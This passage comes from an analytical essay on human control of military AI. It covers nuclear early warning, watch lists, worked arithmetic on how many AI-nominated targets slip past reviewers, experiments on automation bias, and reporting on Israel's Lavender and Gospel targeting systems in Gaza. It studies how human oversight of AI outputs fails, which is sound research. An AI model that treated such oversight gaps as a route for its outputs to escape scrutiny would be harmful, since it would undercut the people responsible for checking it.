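A nuclear early-warning system alerts leaders that missiles may be coming and does not fire weapons itself, so under the definitions above it is plainly decision support. But a missile typically hits its target less than 30 minutes after launch, and in that time leaders have to receive the warning, decide whether to believe it and choose a response.

Advocates of AI in early warning hope that faster processing of sensor data will leave people more time. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because leaders would have to spend extra time checking the AI's output. They give three reasons why checking is necessary. Nobody can tell from a high accuracy rate in tests whether a particular alarm is one of the rare errors. Researchers who try to fool AI systems have found that the systems can make mistakes no person would make. The systems are opaque, so finding out why one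 has raised an alarm also takes time.

As an invented example, if AI cut the time needed to detect a launch from five minutes to one, but officers then needed six minutes to verify the alarm instead of three, the total would fall from eight minutes to seven. Leaders would gain one minute instead of four. If verification took eight minutes, they would have less time than before. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements either. Their argument shows that a gain isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't rule one out. Officers also have to verify alarms from older systems, and a second set of sensors might confirm a launch while officers were still examining the AI's output.

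The rarity problem is also most extreme here. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm has been false. Engineers can only use simulations, or launches made for other purposes, to test whether a system would detect a real attack.

None of the remedies fits very well. Switching the system off would leave leaders without a warning, and questioning its output uses up the minutes they need. In Gaza, if the reports are right, commanders could have relieved the time pressure by asking for fewer targets, but leaders warned of a missile attack can't slow the missile down. Most of the control therefore has to be in place before an alarm, for instance through a rule that leaders won't retaliate based on a single system's alarm.

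### A watch list

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, sorts military AI by whether it is directly involved in lethal force and by how much decision-making people hand over to it. A watch list compiled with AI's help would seem to belong in the least worrying category, because it isn't directly involved in lethal force and an analyst decides whether to add a name, such as a freight broker's.

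The comparison with weapons fits the watch list least well. Blanchard and Bruun limit their study to targeting, though they note that the surveillance and data collection behind analytic systems raise questions under human rights law, which talks about autonomous weapons have largely neglected. They describe harm as passing through a person who accepts a false output and acts on it. Here, the analyst accepts the output and a border officer acts on it two years later. The officer could disregard the entry but has no grounds for doing so, and the analyst who could correct it has moved on to other work and may never hear that anyone stopped the broker. The broker knows that the second phone isn't his, but nobody has told him that it matters.

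Control fails here because nobody is responsible for rechecking the entry, even though the agency has two years to discover its mistake. The most useful measure that Amoroso and colleagues propose is therefore a clear assignment of responsibility. Their point about blame also applies. An official who removes a name will have to answer for it if the person later supplies a bomb, but officials rarely face consequences for leaving an innocent man on the list.

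Some of the limits used to control autonomous weapons are also useful for analytic systems. A commander can limit how long a munition searches and what it may attack. Similarly, an agency could make each watchlist entry expire after six months unless an analyst renews it from the original evidence. It could also allow border officers to ask someone a few extra questions because of an entry, but not to detain them on that basis.

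## What "maximising" human control could mean

If watch-list entries expire every six months, analysts get a regular chance to correct old mistakes. But each renewal takes time that they could have spent checking new names, so they may have less control over new names. An agency that promises to maximise human control has to decide whether it wants more control over old entries or new ones.

No government appears to have settled what maximising human control means. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and responsibility but urges the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous weapons, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published the same month would order a review of AI systems capable of "selecting, recommending,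 or engaging targets" without "meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment". Because it covers "recommending", the review would include analytic AI. But "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are both minimum standards, and neither defines what more control would consist of for an agency that already meets them.

A NATO research group found broad agreement that people must keep meaningful control of military AI, but different views on what that involves in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The group listed 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to training, and concluded that there was no universal solution.

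### Five things an agency could maximise

People can gain control at one step and lose it at another. Adding AI to a system usually redistributes tasks between people and software without giving the software the whole job, as Enemark explained in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee. For analytic AI, there are at least five candidates for the thing to maximise:

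- **approvals**, the share of outputs that a person approves before anyone acts on them
- **errors stopped**, the share of wrong outputs that people catch in time
- **say over data and thresholds**, the extent to which people have deliberately chosen what goes into the system and what comes out
- **ability to understand and reverse**, how easily someone can find out why the system produced an output and undo its effects
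- **answerability**, how clearly everyone knows who must answer for the result.

Approvals are the easiest to count, and lawmakers often ask for them. A bill that three members of the US House introduced in July 2026 would subject every intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A human in the loop is a person who takes a direct part in a process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) objects that the phrase sets no standard for how well the person does that part, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only supervises if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car in front. An official who adds the freight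 broker to a watch list is in the loop for the listing but not for the phone match that led to it.

Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026), made a similar point to members of Congress in September 2026. She testified that an approval button does not demonstrate control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The person pressing it also needs time, information and the power to challenge the system. The House bill would partly address this by also requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI.

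The same month, after reports of AI failures in military and intelligence operations, three senior senators wrote that "no disseminated intelligence product" should contain AI-generated errors, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. An agency could meet that standard by disseminating nothing. It could also hand the checking to a second piece of software, if that software caught more errors than analysts did. Stopping errors is one of the main reasons for wanting human control, but an agency could stop more errors while reducing that control.

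People have the most say over data and thresholds long before anyone reads an output. An essay from the Hoover Institution makes the same point about the design of autonomous weapons. In the explosives case, the team leader who lowered the threshold from 80 to 60 added 28 people to the list, more than an analyst could look into in two days. But someone who sets a threshold never considers any particular person. An analyst who can trace the phone match and get the broker's name removed has a different kind of control. It depends on the analyst having time to use it and on the harm being reversible, which is true of a watch-list entry but not of an air strike.

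It can be clear who is answerable for a system even when that person has almost no control over it. An agency could, for example, name one duty officer as responsible for 1,000 nominations a day. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to people in this position, who take the blame when a system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

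These aims often compete for time, because an analyst who must approve every output has less time to understand each one. They can also conflict over who should be in charge. If a ministry fixes one threshold for every office, senior officials gain a say over the system, but a local analyst who knows that the threshold works badly in her region can no longer correct it. And if dozens of engineers, managers and lawyers each get a say over the data, it becomes harder to identify who is responsible for the result.

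### How many errors get past a reviewer

The conflict between approving more and stopping more errors is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a system produces N outputs, that a share e of them are wrong, and that a reviewer catches a wrong one with probability c. Then:

wrong outputs acted on = N × e × (1 − c)

The catch rate, c, depends on how long the reviewer spends on each item, so c falls when the reviewer checks more items in the same number of hours.

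In a hypothetical case, a system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and the agency has 40 hours of review time. If analysts review everything, they have 2.4 minutes per nomination. If they catch 20 percent of the errors at that speed, 80 wrong nominations pass.

The agency could instead have analysts review only the 250 riskiest nominations, for 9.6 minutes each. Suppose these contain 70 of the 100 errors and the extra time raises the catch rate to 70 percent. The analysts then catch 49 errors and miss 21. Another 30 errors pass among the 750 nominations that nobody reviews, for a total of 51 missed errors.

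The agency could also accept fewer nominations. If it keeps 250 at random, about 25 of them will be wrong, and analysts who spend 9.6 minutes on each nomination will miss about 7.5 of those 25. But the agency will have discarded the other 750, about 675 of which were correct.

Reviewers also reject some correct items, which a catch rate doesn't measure. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Effective review changes the outcome when, and only when, an output is wrong, so an agency has to count both missed errors and rejected correct items. If r is the probability that a reviewer rejects a correct item, review of all N outputs loses N × (1 − e) × r correct ones. The table assumes that r is 5 percent at either speed.

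| What the agency does | Minutes per reviewed item | Wrong items acted on | Correct items lost | Items acted on that nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 1,000 | 2.4 | 80 | 45 | 0 |
| Reviews the riskiest 250 | 9.6 | 51 | 9 | 750 |
| Accepts and reviews a random 250 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 686 | 0 |

Reviewing everything produces the most approvals and the most wrong targets. Reviewing the riskiest quarter leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it would probably be unlawful under a rule that a person must approve each target. Accepting only 250 avoids about 43 more wrong targets than reviewing the riskiest 250 but loses about 677 more correct ones, so it is better only if acting on a wrong nomination is at least 16 times as bad as losing a correct one. Many people would accept that ratio if a wrong nomination meant bombing a family's house and a lost one meant leaving a depot alone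 for another week. They might not accept it at a port, where a wrong flag delays a lorry by an hour and a lost one lets a bomb through.

Targeted review depends on knowing where the errors are. If the agency picked its 250 at random but still acted on all the others, analysts would catch only 17 or 18 errors, fewer than the 20 they catch by rushing through everything. For targeted review to catch more, the riskiest 250 need to contain at least 29 errors, only slightly more than the 25 expected by chance. But if the agency measures risk by the system's own confidence scores, the errors with the highest scores will be among the 750 that nobody reads.

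Some campaigners want to limit the workload. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) asks that the speed and scale of military AI stay within the "cognitive capacities" of its users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that, without a minimum time per decision, an operator becomes a rubber stamp. In the invented case, a minimum of 9.6 minutes per nomination would force the agency to accept fewer nominations or quadruple its review time to 160 hours. With 160 hours, analysts could examine all 1,000 nominations properly, and 30 errors would pass.

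Engineers can also reduce the error rate, but reviewers may then become less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The research found that people make more such errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an improved system gets 50 nominations wrong instead of 100. If reviewers then catch only 40 percent of errors instead of 70 percent, 30 wrong nominations pass, as before.

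These sums leave out the system's misses, which reviewers never see, and any judgement that can't be checked against a known answer, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. A policy note from HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, warns that decision-support systems may reduce that judgement to a calculation. An agency that counted only misidentified targets might not notice if its officers had stopped making that judgement at all.

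### When less human involvement is better

The same arithmetic gives a reason to involve people less. When analysts rush through all 1,000 nominations, they stop 20 wrong ones but also reject 45 correct ones. If the system improved until only ten nominations in 1,000 were wrong, and the analysts performed as before, they would reject about 50 correct nominations to stop two wrong ones. Review would still be worthwhile if a wrong attack were more than 25 times as bad as a missed opportunity, but probably not for translations or routine warnings.

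People also have a poor record of identifying targets. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to mistaken identity. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concluded that requiring a person to make the final decision to fire wouldn't remove the danger to civilians, and that the UN talks should focus on preventing mistaken attacks.

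In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is never overcome by anger or fear. Psychologists have found that real people fall far short of this, particularly in danger. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, and he would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification".

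Much of this applies to analysts too. An analyst reading her three-hundredth nomination of the day falls short of the ideal reviewer, just as a frightened soldier falls short of the ideal combatant. But evidence that people make mistakes doesn't show that a particular system makes fewer. CNA recommends comparing the rates at which autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, and an agency would need to compare its analysts and its software in the same way. CNA's evidence also supports moving people's work to an earlier stage rather than removing them. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness.

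The best-known example of people making things worse is from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when it should be followed. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it.

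If this account is right, the crew could overrule the machine, as many advocates of human control want, and killed civilians by doing so. The Patriot crews in 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting a system that was wrong. These cases don't show which mistake is more common, but they do suggest that the power to stop an attack should be treated differently from the power to start one. Suppose the Vincennes could have fired only if both the crew and Aegis had classified the aircraft as hostile. On Kahn and colleagues' account, the airliner would have survived, and a person would still have had to approve every shot. But the ship would have been unable to defend itself whenever Aegis mistook an attacker for an airliner.

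Review also takes time, and people can die because of the delay. If one analyst works through the invented queue alone, the last item waits 40 working hours. That may be acceptable for an item about a depot that has stood in the same place for years, but not for a warning that a bomb is on its way to the port. David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that some weapons now arrive before a person could assess the threat, so people will have to set the rules in advance and supervise.

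In Ukraine, keeping people involved in drone operations has put them in danger. One brigade reportedly lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. This is a strong reason to automate drones, but it gives little support for automating analysis because most analysts can work far from the front.

### Dignity and responsibility

None of these calculations will persuade someone who thinks a person must make the decision to kill, whatever the error rates. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, held this view. He accepted that a machine might be more accurate than a person, but thought it could not do justice to the gravity of the decision and that a human being had to "decide afresh" each time.

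Heller replies that autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people wrote, so people, not the weapons, have decided to kill. This is a good answer to the complaint that a machine made the decision, but it doesn't give Heyns what he asked for, because someone who wrote a rule months earlier can't consider afresh whether to kill a particular person.

A reviewer who has 2.4 minutes per nomination and misses four errors out of five is hardly making a fresh decision. The argument from dignity therefore still applies to analytic AI, even though a person orders each attack. It gives little support to approving as many nominations as possible, and more to accepting fewer and thinking about each one properly, even when that means giving up hundreds of correct targets.

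The argument is strongest where someone's life is at stake, and perhaps extends to their liberty. But it is not a reason to have people read the 20 million messages a day that the agency in the explosives case collects. More human involvement there would mean more strangers reading private messages.

Another reason to keep people involved is that software can't be held responsible for a death. Omand thinks that automation could make responsibility clearer. Commanders would decide in advance how much weight a system should give to military gain and to civilian harm, and the system would log how it applied those weights. The person responsible for a mistake would be "the commander who set the weights". Investigators might well learn more from such a log than from an officer's memory of three seconds under fire. But if the software mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the commander's weights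 may have been reasonable. The fault then lies with whoever chose the training data or decided that the system was ready, so a log helps only if it also covers those decisions.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements must remain human, because their current oversight can't keep up with targeting at machine speed. This would require human involvement in certain decisions rather than increase it everywhere. An agency could insist, for example, that a named person with enough time to examine the evidence approve every attack, and then choose the least harmful arrangement that meets that rule. For the 1,000 nominations, the rule excludes both rushing through them all and reviewing only the riskiest 250, even though the second option stops more errors than the first. The agency would have to accept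 fewer nominations or find another 120 hours of review.

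## How well people catch errors in a machine's recommendations

In the case of the 1,000 nominations, the catch rates of 20 percent for rushed reviewers and 70 percent for unhurried ones were invented. Researchers have measured how people respond to right and wrong advice from machines, but they have seldom tested working intelligence analysts, and the advice they used often contained far more errors than a good system would make. Some experiments suggest that people trust machines too much and others that they trust them too little, partly because the researchers counted different things.

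### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert. In the explosives case, an analyst makes an error of commission if she lists the freight broker because the model attributed someone else's phone to him. She makes an error of omission if she passes over a real supplier's messages because the model didn't flag him. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, trusting a machine too little.

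How much trust is too much depends on how accurate the machine is. Someone who always follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will make five mistakes, but following it may still be sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, uses terms that apply to single decisions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is telling the two kinds of advice apart and acting accordingly. Appropriate reliance is close to what effective review requires.

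### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied the supposed adviser, whether it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training, and whether the advice was right.

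The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
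| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 percent understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. Out of every 100 trials with the public, about 50 contained wrong advice, and people followed it in nine of those 50, or 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues also calculated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and people's knowledge and opinions of AI. The adjusted rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, so the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often.

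Even these rates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. There were only two possible answers, so people whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the advice and could not be misled by it.

A bigger problem is that the 45 percent figure for rejecting correct advice probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even when the AI agreed with it. A cadet who answered "friendly", received the advice "friendly" and kept that answer would be counted as rejecting advice. The paper uses this figure to conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But if only half the trials contained correct advice, 45 percent of all trials is about 90 percent of those, and it is hard to believe that people turned down nine corrections in ten. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the first answer, but its totals are too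 large for that. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 1,560 trials in total, including those where the advice matched the first answer.

The cadets' practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often they really rejected correct advice. They were right 77 percent of the time in untimed practice. If their first answers were equally good in the experiment, correct advice contradicted a wrong answer in about 59 trials, and they accepted the correction in about 29, or half. They probably made more mistakes when timed, and so rejected more than half of the corrections. People do seem to have refused a lot of good advice, but the published figure doesn't show the rate. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

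The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. The two surveys were three years apart, during which many people got used to AI. The cadets were volunteers from one course who received a tiny amount of course credit, and most hadn't yet commanded anyone. They were also much better at the task than the public, who scored 52 percent in practice, barely above guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they don't claim to have shown that West Point's training caused it. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because nobody had the chance to act on something the adviser had failed to mention.

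The 702 young people came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), which measured how often people changed their answers. It estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. The paper's explanation is that novices distrust AI, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and more knowledge teaches them its limits. The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, so their results fit the part of this pattern where the rate falls as knowledge increases.

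But half the advice was right, so people who changed their answers less often may have resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. A better measure is how often a change was an improvement. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half the changes made by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This supports the authors' explanation, although few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

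### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

The largest recent experiments on military personnel, published as *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026), found no automation bias. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, and the difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

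This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to software. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch its errors, because the outcome Shereshevsky describes is approval. Suppose soldiers approve 70 of 100 strikes proposed by officers and 60 of 100 proposed by a system, and ten proposals in each hundred are wrong. If they approve seven of the officers' ten wrong proposals and six of the system's, they are warier of the system but no better at telling its wrong proposals from its right ones. Participants also had no long queue of targets and no commander demanding a faster pace, unlike officers who reportedly hurried their approvals in Gaza.

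*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched short films in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner operating a gun remotely to protect a patrol, and had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who walked into view. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect, and others had none.

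Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision. The trainees needed help in one set of films, where they were right much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees trusted their own eyes, and that they may have ignored all the labels because they were warned at the start that labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

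### Work closer to an analyst's

Gunners can look at the stranger for themselves, but analysts more often work through a list of candidates that software has selected and ranked. Passport officers do the same when they check applications for fraud. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and returns the closest matches. If one of them shows the same person under a different name, the application may be fraudulent.

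Passport officers make mistakes when matching faces even without a list of candidates from software. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that officers comparing photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14 percent of the "fraudulent" photographs, which showed someone else. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of officers using candidate lists. For each applicant, software searched a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned eight faces. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and participants had 18 seconds to find it or decide that it wasn't there.

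Students and other untrained people were right 47.6 percent of the time. Passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job did about the same, at 48.1 percent. The only group that did well was a set of seven specialist examiners, who spent much of their time comparing faces and were right 69.1 percent of the time.

Better search software can make this job harder, because searching more photographs turns up closer lookalikes for the officer to tell apart. Face recognition has improved greatly since 2015, so the list probably includes the right person more often, but that doesn't make the officer any better at recognising him.

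The officers in that experiment had only a set of faces to judge. In other experiments, participants also saw a label stating whether two photographs matched. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people generally did worse with a wrong label than with one that left the question open, and concludes that overruling a wrong judgement is harder than making a correct one unaided.

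This seems to contradict the Australian experiment, in which wrong labels had no detectable effect. The results probably differ because most people feel sure they can recognise a rifle but are uncertain when comparing strangers' faces, so they look for help. Horowitz and Kahn found the same pattern with aircraft. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect scores. Much intelligence analysis is more like comparing faces than recognising a rifle, because an analyst can't see at a glance whether, for example, two phones belong to one man.

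The experiment in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an analyst's whole task, but it didn't test whether people catch errors. Thirty people had half an hour to assess a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles, many of them irrelevant. Some, chosen at random, could use an AI tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. The others had an ordinary keyword search. Those with the AI tool produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts, but they were no more confident in their sources. The result shows that AI can help people under time pressure. Testing whether they would notice a mistake would have required planting one in the tool's answers.

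The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports evidence of automation bias in medicine too, including in diagnosis. Radiologists are a useful comparison because, like image analysts, they look for rare signs in many pictures. But radiologists often learn from later tests whether they were right, while an analyst may never find out.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In the aircraft experiment, half the advice was wrong. An agency wouldn't keep a system that bad. A calculation partly explains why people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one.

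Suppose a reviewer working alone would classify 90 percent of items correctly, each item has two possible answers, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, the two will disagree on 260 items in 1,000. She will be right about 180 of those and the system about 80, so she should usually trust herself. If engineers improve the system until it is right 99 percent of the time, the two will disagree on 108 items. If she overruled the system on all of them, she would correct nine errors and introduce 99.

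A sensible reviewer would therefore learn to doubt herself when she disagreed with the system. The system's accuracy warrants this trust, so it isn't automation bias. But if she always gives way, her review catches none of the system's errors. To catch the nine without adding the 99, she needs evidence that the system didn't have, or some other way to tell which disagreements matter.

It is also hard to stay attentive when errors are rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The officers they tested checked about 60 lists a day, so an officer would come across a fraud about once every seven working days. An officer who misses one will usually never hear about it, and may take the lack of complaints as proof of good work. Laboratory studies of identity checks have found that people detect false identities less well when only 10 percent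 of the photographs are mismatches. White and colleagues therefore expect officers to do worse at work than in the experiment, where half the lists contained a match. They suggest measuring this by slipping known matches into the daily workload.

### Time pressure and explanations

Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, citing research from 2010, that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress. The aircraft experiments are consistent with this but can't isolate the effect of time. In the harder rounds of the nine-country study, people had less time and saw less of the aircraft, and they changed their answers about three percentage points more often. When the decisive feature is hidden, taking advice is reasonable however much time there is.

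More time helps only if people use it. In the first of White and colleagues' two face recognition experiments, students could look at each list for as long as they liked. They averaged about ten seconds per list, completing about 300 in 50 minutes, and were right less than half the time. A rule that gives analysts ten minutes per nomination could have the same result if they decide in the first ten seconds.

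Explanations might slow people down and give them something to check. In the Israeli experiments, the difference in approval between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and according to the abstract, explanatory features led to more thoughtful evaluations. But if explanations only make people more willing to approve, people will approve more wrong strikes as well as more right ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review also found that the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently.

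An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors when it gives her a way to find out that the system is wrong. "These phones belong to one man because their movements are 92 percent similar" gives an analyst a reason to agree but no way to check the claim. A link to the call records might show her that the phones were once in different towns at the same time. Fluent writing can also persuade without offering anything to check. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. None of the military experiments described here tested whether this happens.

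### When people caught errors

People reviewed advice best when they were good at the task and could check the advice against something they could see. The cadets had both advantages in the easier rounds but still followed about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is a good habit, but it couldn't help the cadets in this experiment because the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. An agency whose analysts behave this way needs to give them honest test results.

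Having a stake in the outcome seems to help as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who had no stake in the task and gained by finishing quickly. In all four studies that didn't find automation bias, experts did something close to their real work. Other studies of this kind did find it, but their evidence was much weaker. Thirteen studies is a small number, and they differed in other ways, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that analysts will behave like people paid by the task.

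Checking also has to be easy. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants labelled data using suggestions marked as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An analyst who must write a page of justification to reject an AI's draft faces a similar obstacle.

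The passport officers showed that professional motivation doesn't guarantee ability. Their individual scores, including those of the specialist examiners, ranged from 20 to 85 percent and had no relation to their years of service. An agency could therefore gain a lot by testing people before choosing its reviewers. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* examined this idea using the same kind of candidate list. It is unclear whether the specialists in the 2015 experiment did better because of talent, training or working together. They picked the wrong face much less often than other people did, but when the right face was on the list, they were just as likely to say that it wasn't there.

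## Human approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza

Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In the war that followed, Israeli intelligence officers reviewed AI-generated targets for air strikes. Outsiders don't know how many of those targets were wrong or how long most reviews took. The public evidence comes mainly from unnamed officers and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which deny much of what the officers said.

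### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings, tunnels and other physical targets. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished in the NZ Herald, describes it as a system that combines estimates from many algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

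*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, reported that the software of the same name gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The score expressed how likely the person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained the software on known members. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often could raise someone's score. At its peak, the software marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

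"Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family's home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

On this account, people acted at several points before a strike on a suspected junior militant. Someone set the score at which a person counted as a member of a militant group, an officer checked the name Lavender had produced, someone entered that name into the tracking system, and someone compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit. The argument about human approval is mostly about the officer's check.

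### Twenty seconds per target

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. One of them, a senior officer called B., is the source of the claim that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant. B. checked only that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the armed wings had no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human".

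According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it had correctly linked 90 percent of them to Hamas, an error rate of about 10 percent. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying evidence. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 of them wrongly.

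The rate may not have held when the threshold changed. B. said that the size of the list changed constantly with the threshold, and that a lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold provides little information about the people added by a lower one. The rate also depends on who counted as a member of Hamas. One source said that the training data included employees of a Hamas-run ministry whom he did not consider militants.

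B.'s check could not have caught most of these mistakes. He said the most common one occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. If, for example, a fifth of the people Lavender wrongly marked were women, an officer who checked only for sex would catch at most 20 percent of the errors. Spending five hours on the same check instead of 20 seconds would not catch any more, so the narrowness of the check limited the review more than the lack of time did.

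Outsiders can't tell how typical B. was. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, so his anonymity alone isn't suspicious. After an earlier investigation of the Gospel, Abraham told Democracy Now! (2023) that military censors had to vet everything he published and that his knowledge was incomplete. Censors presumably look for secrets, so their clearance doesn't confirm that a claim is true.

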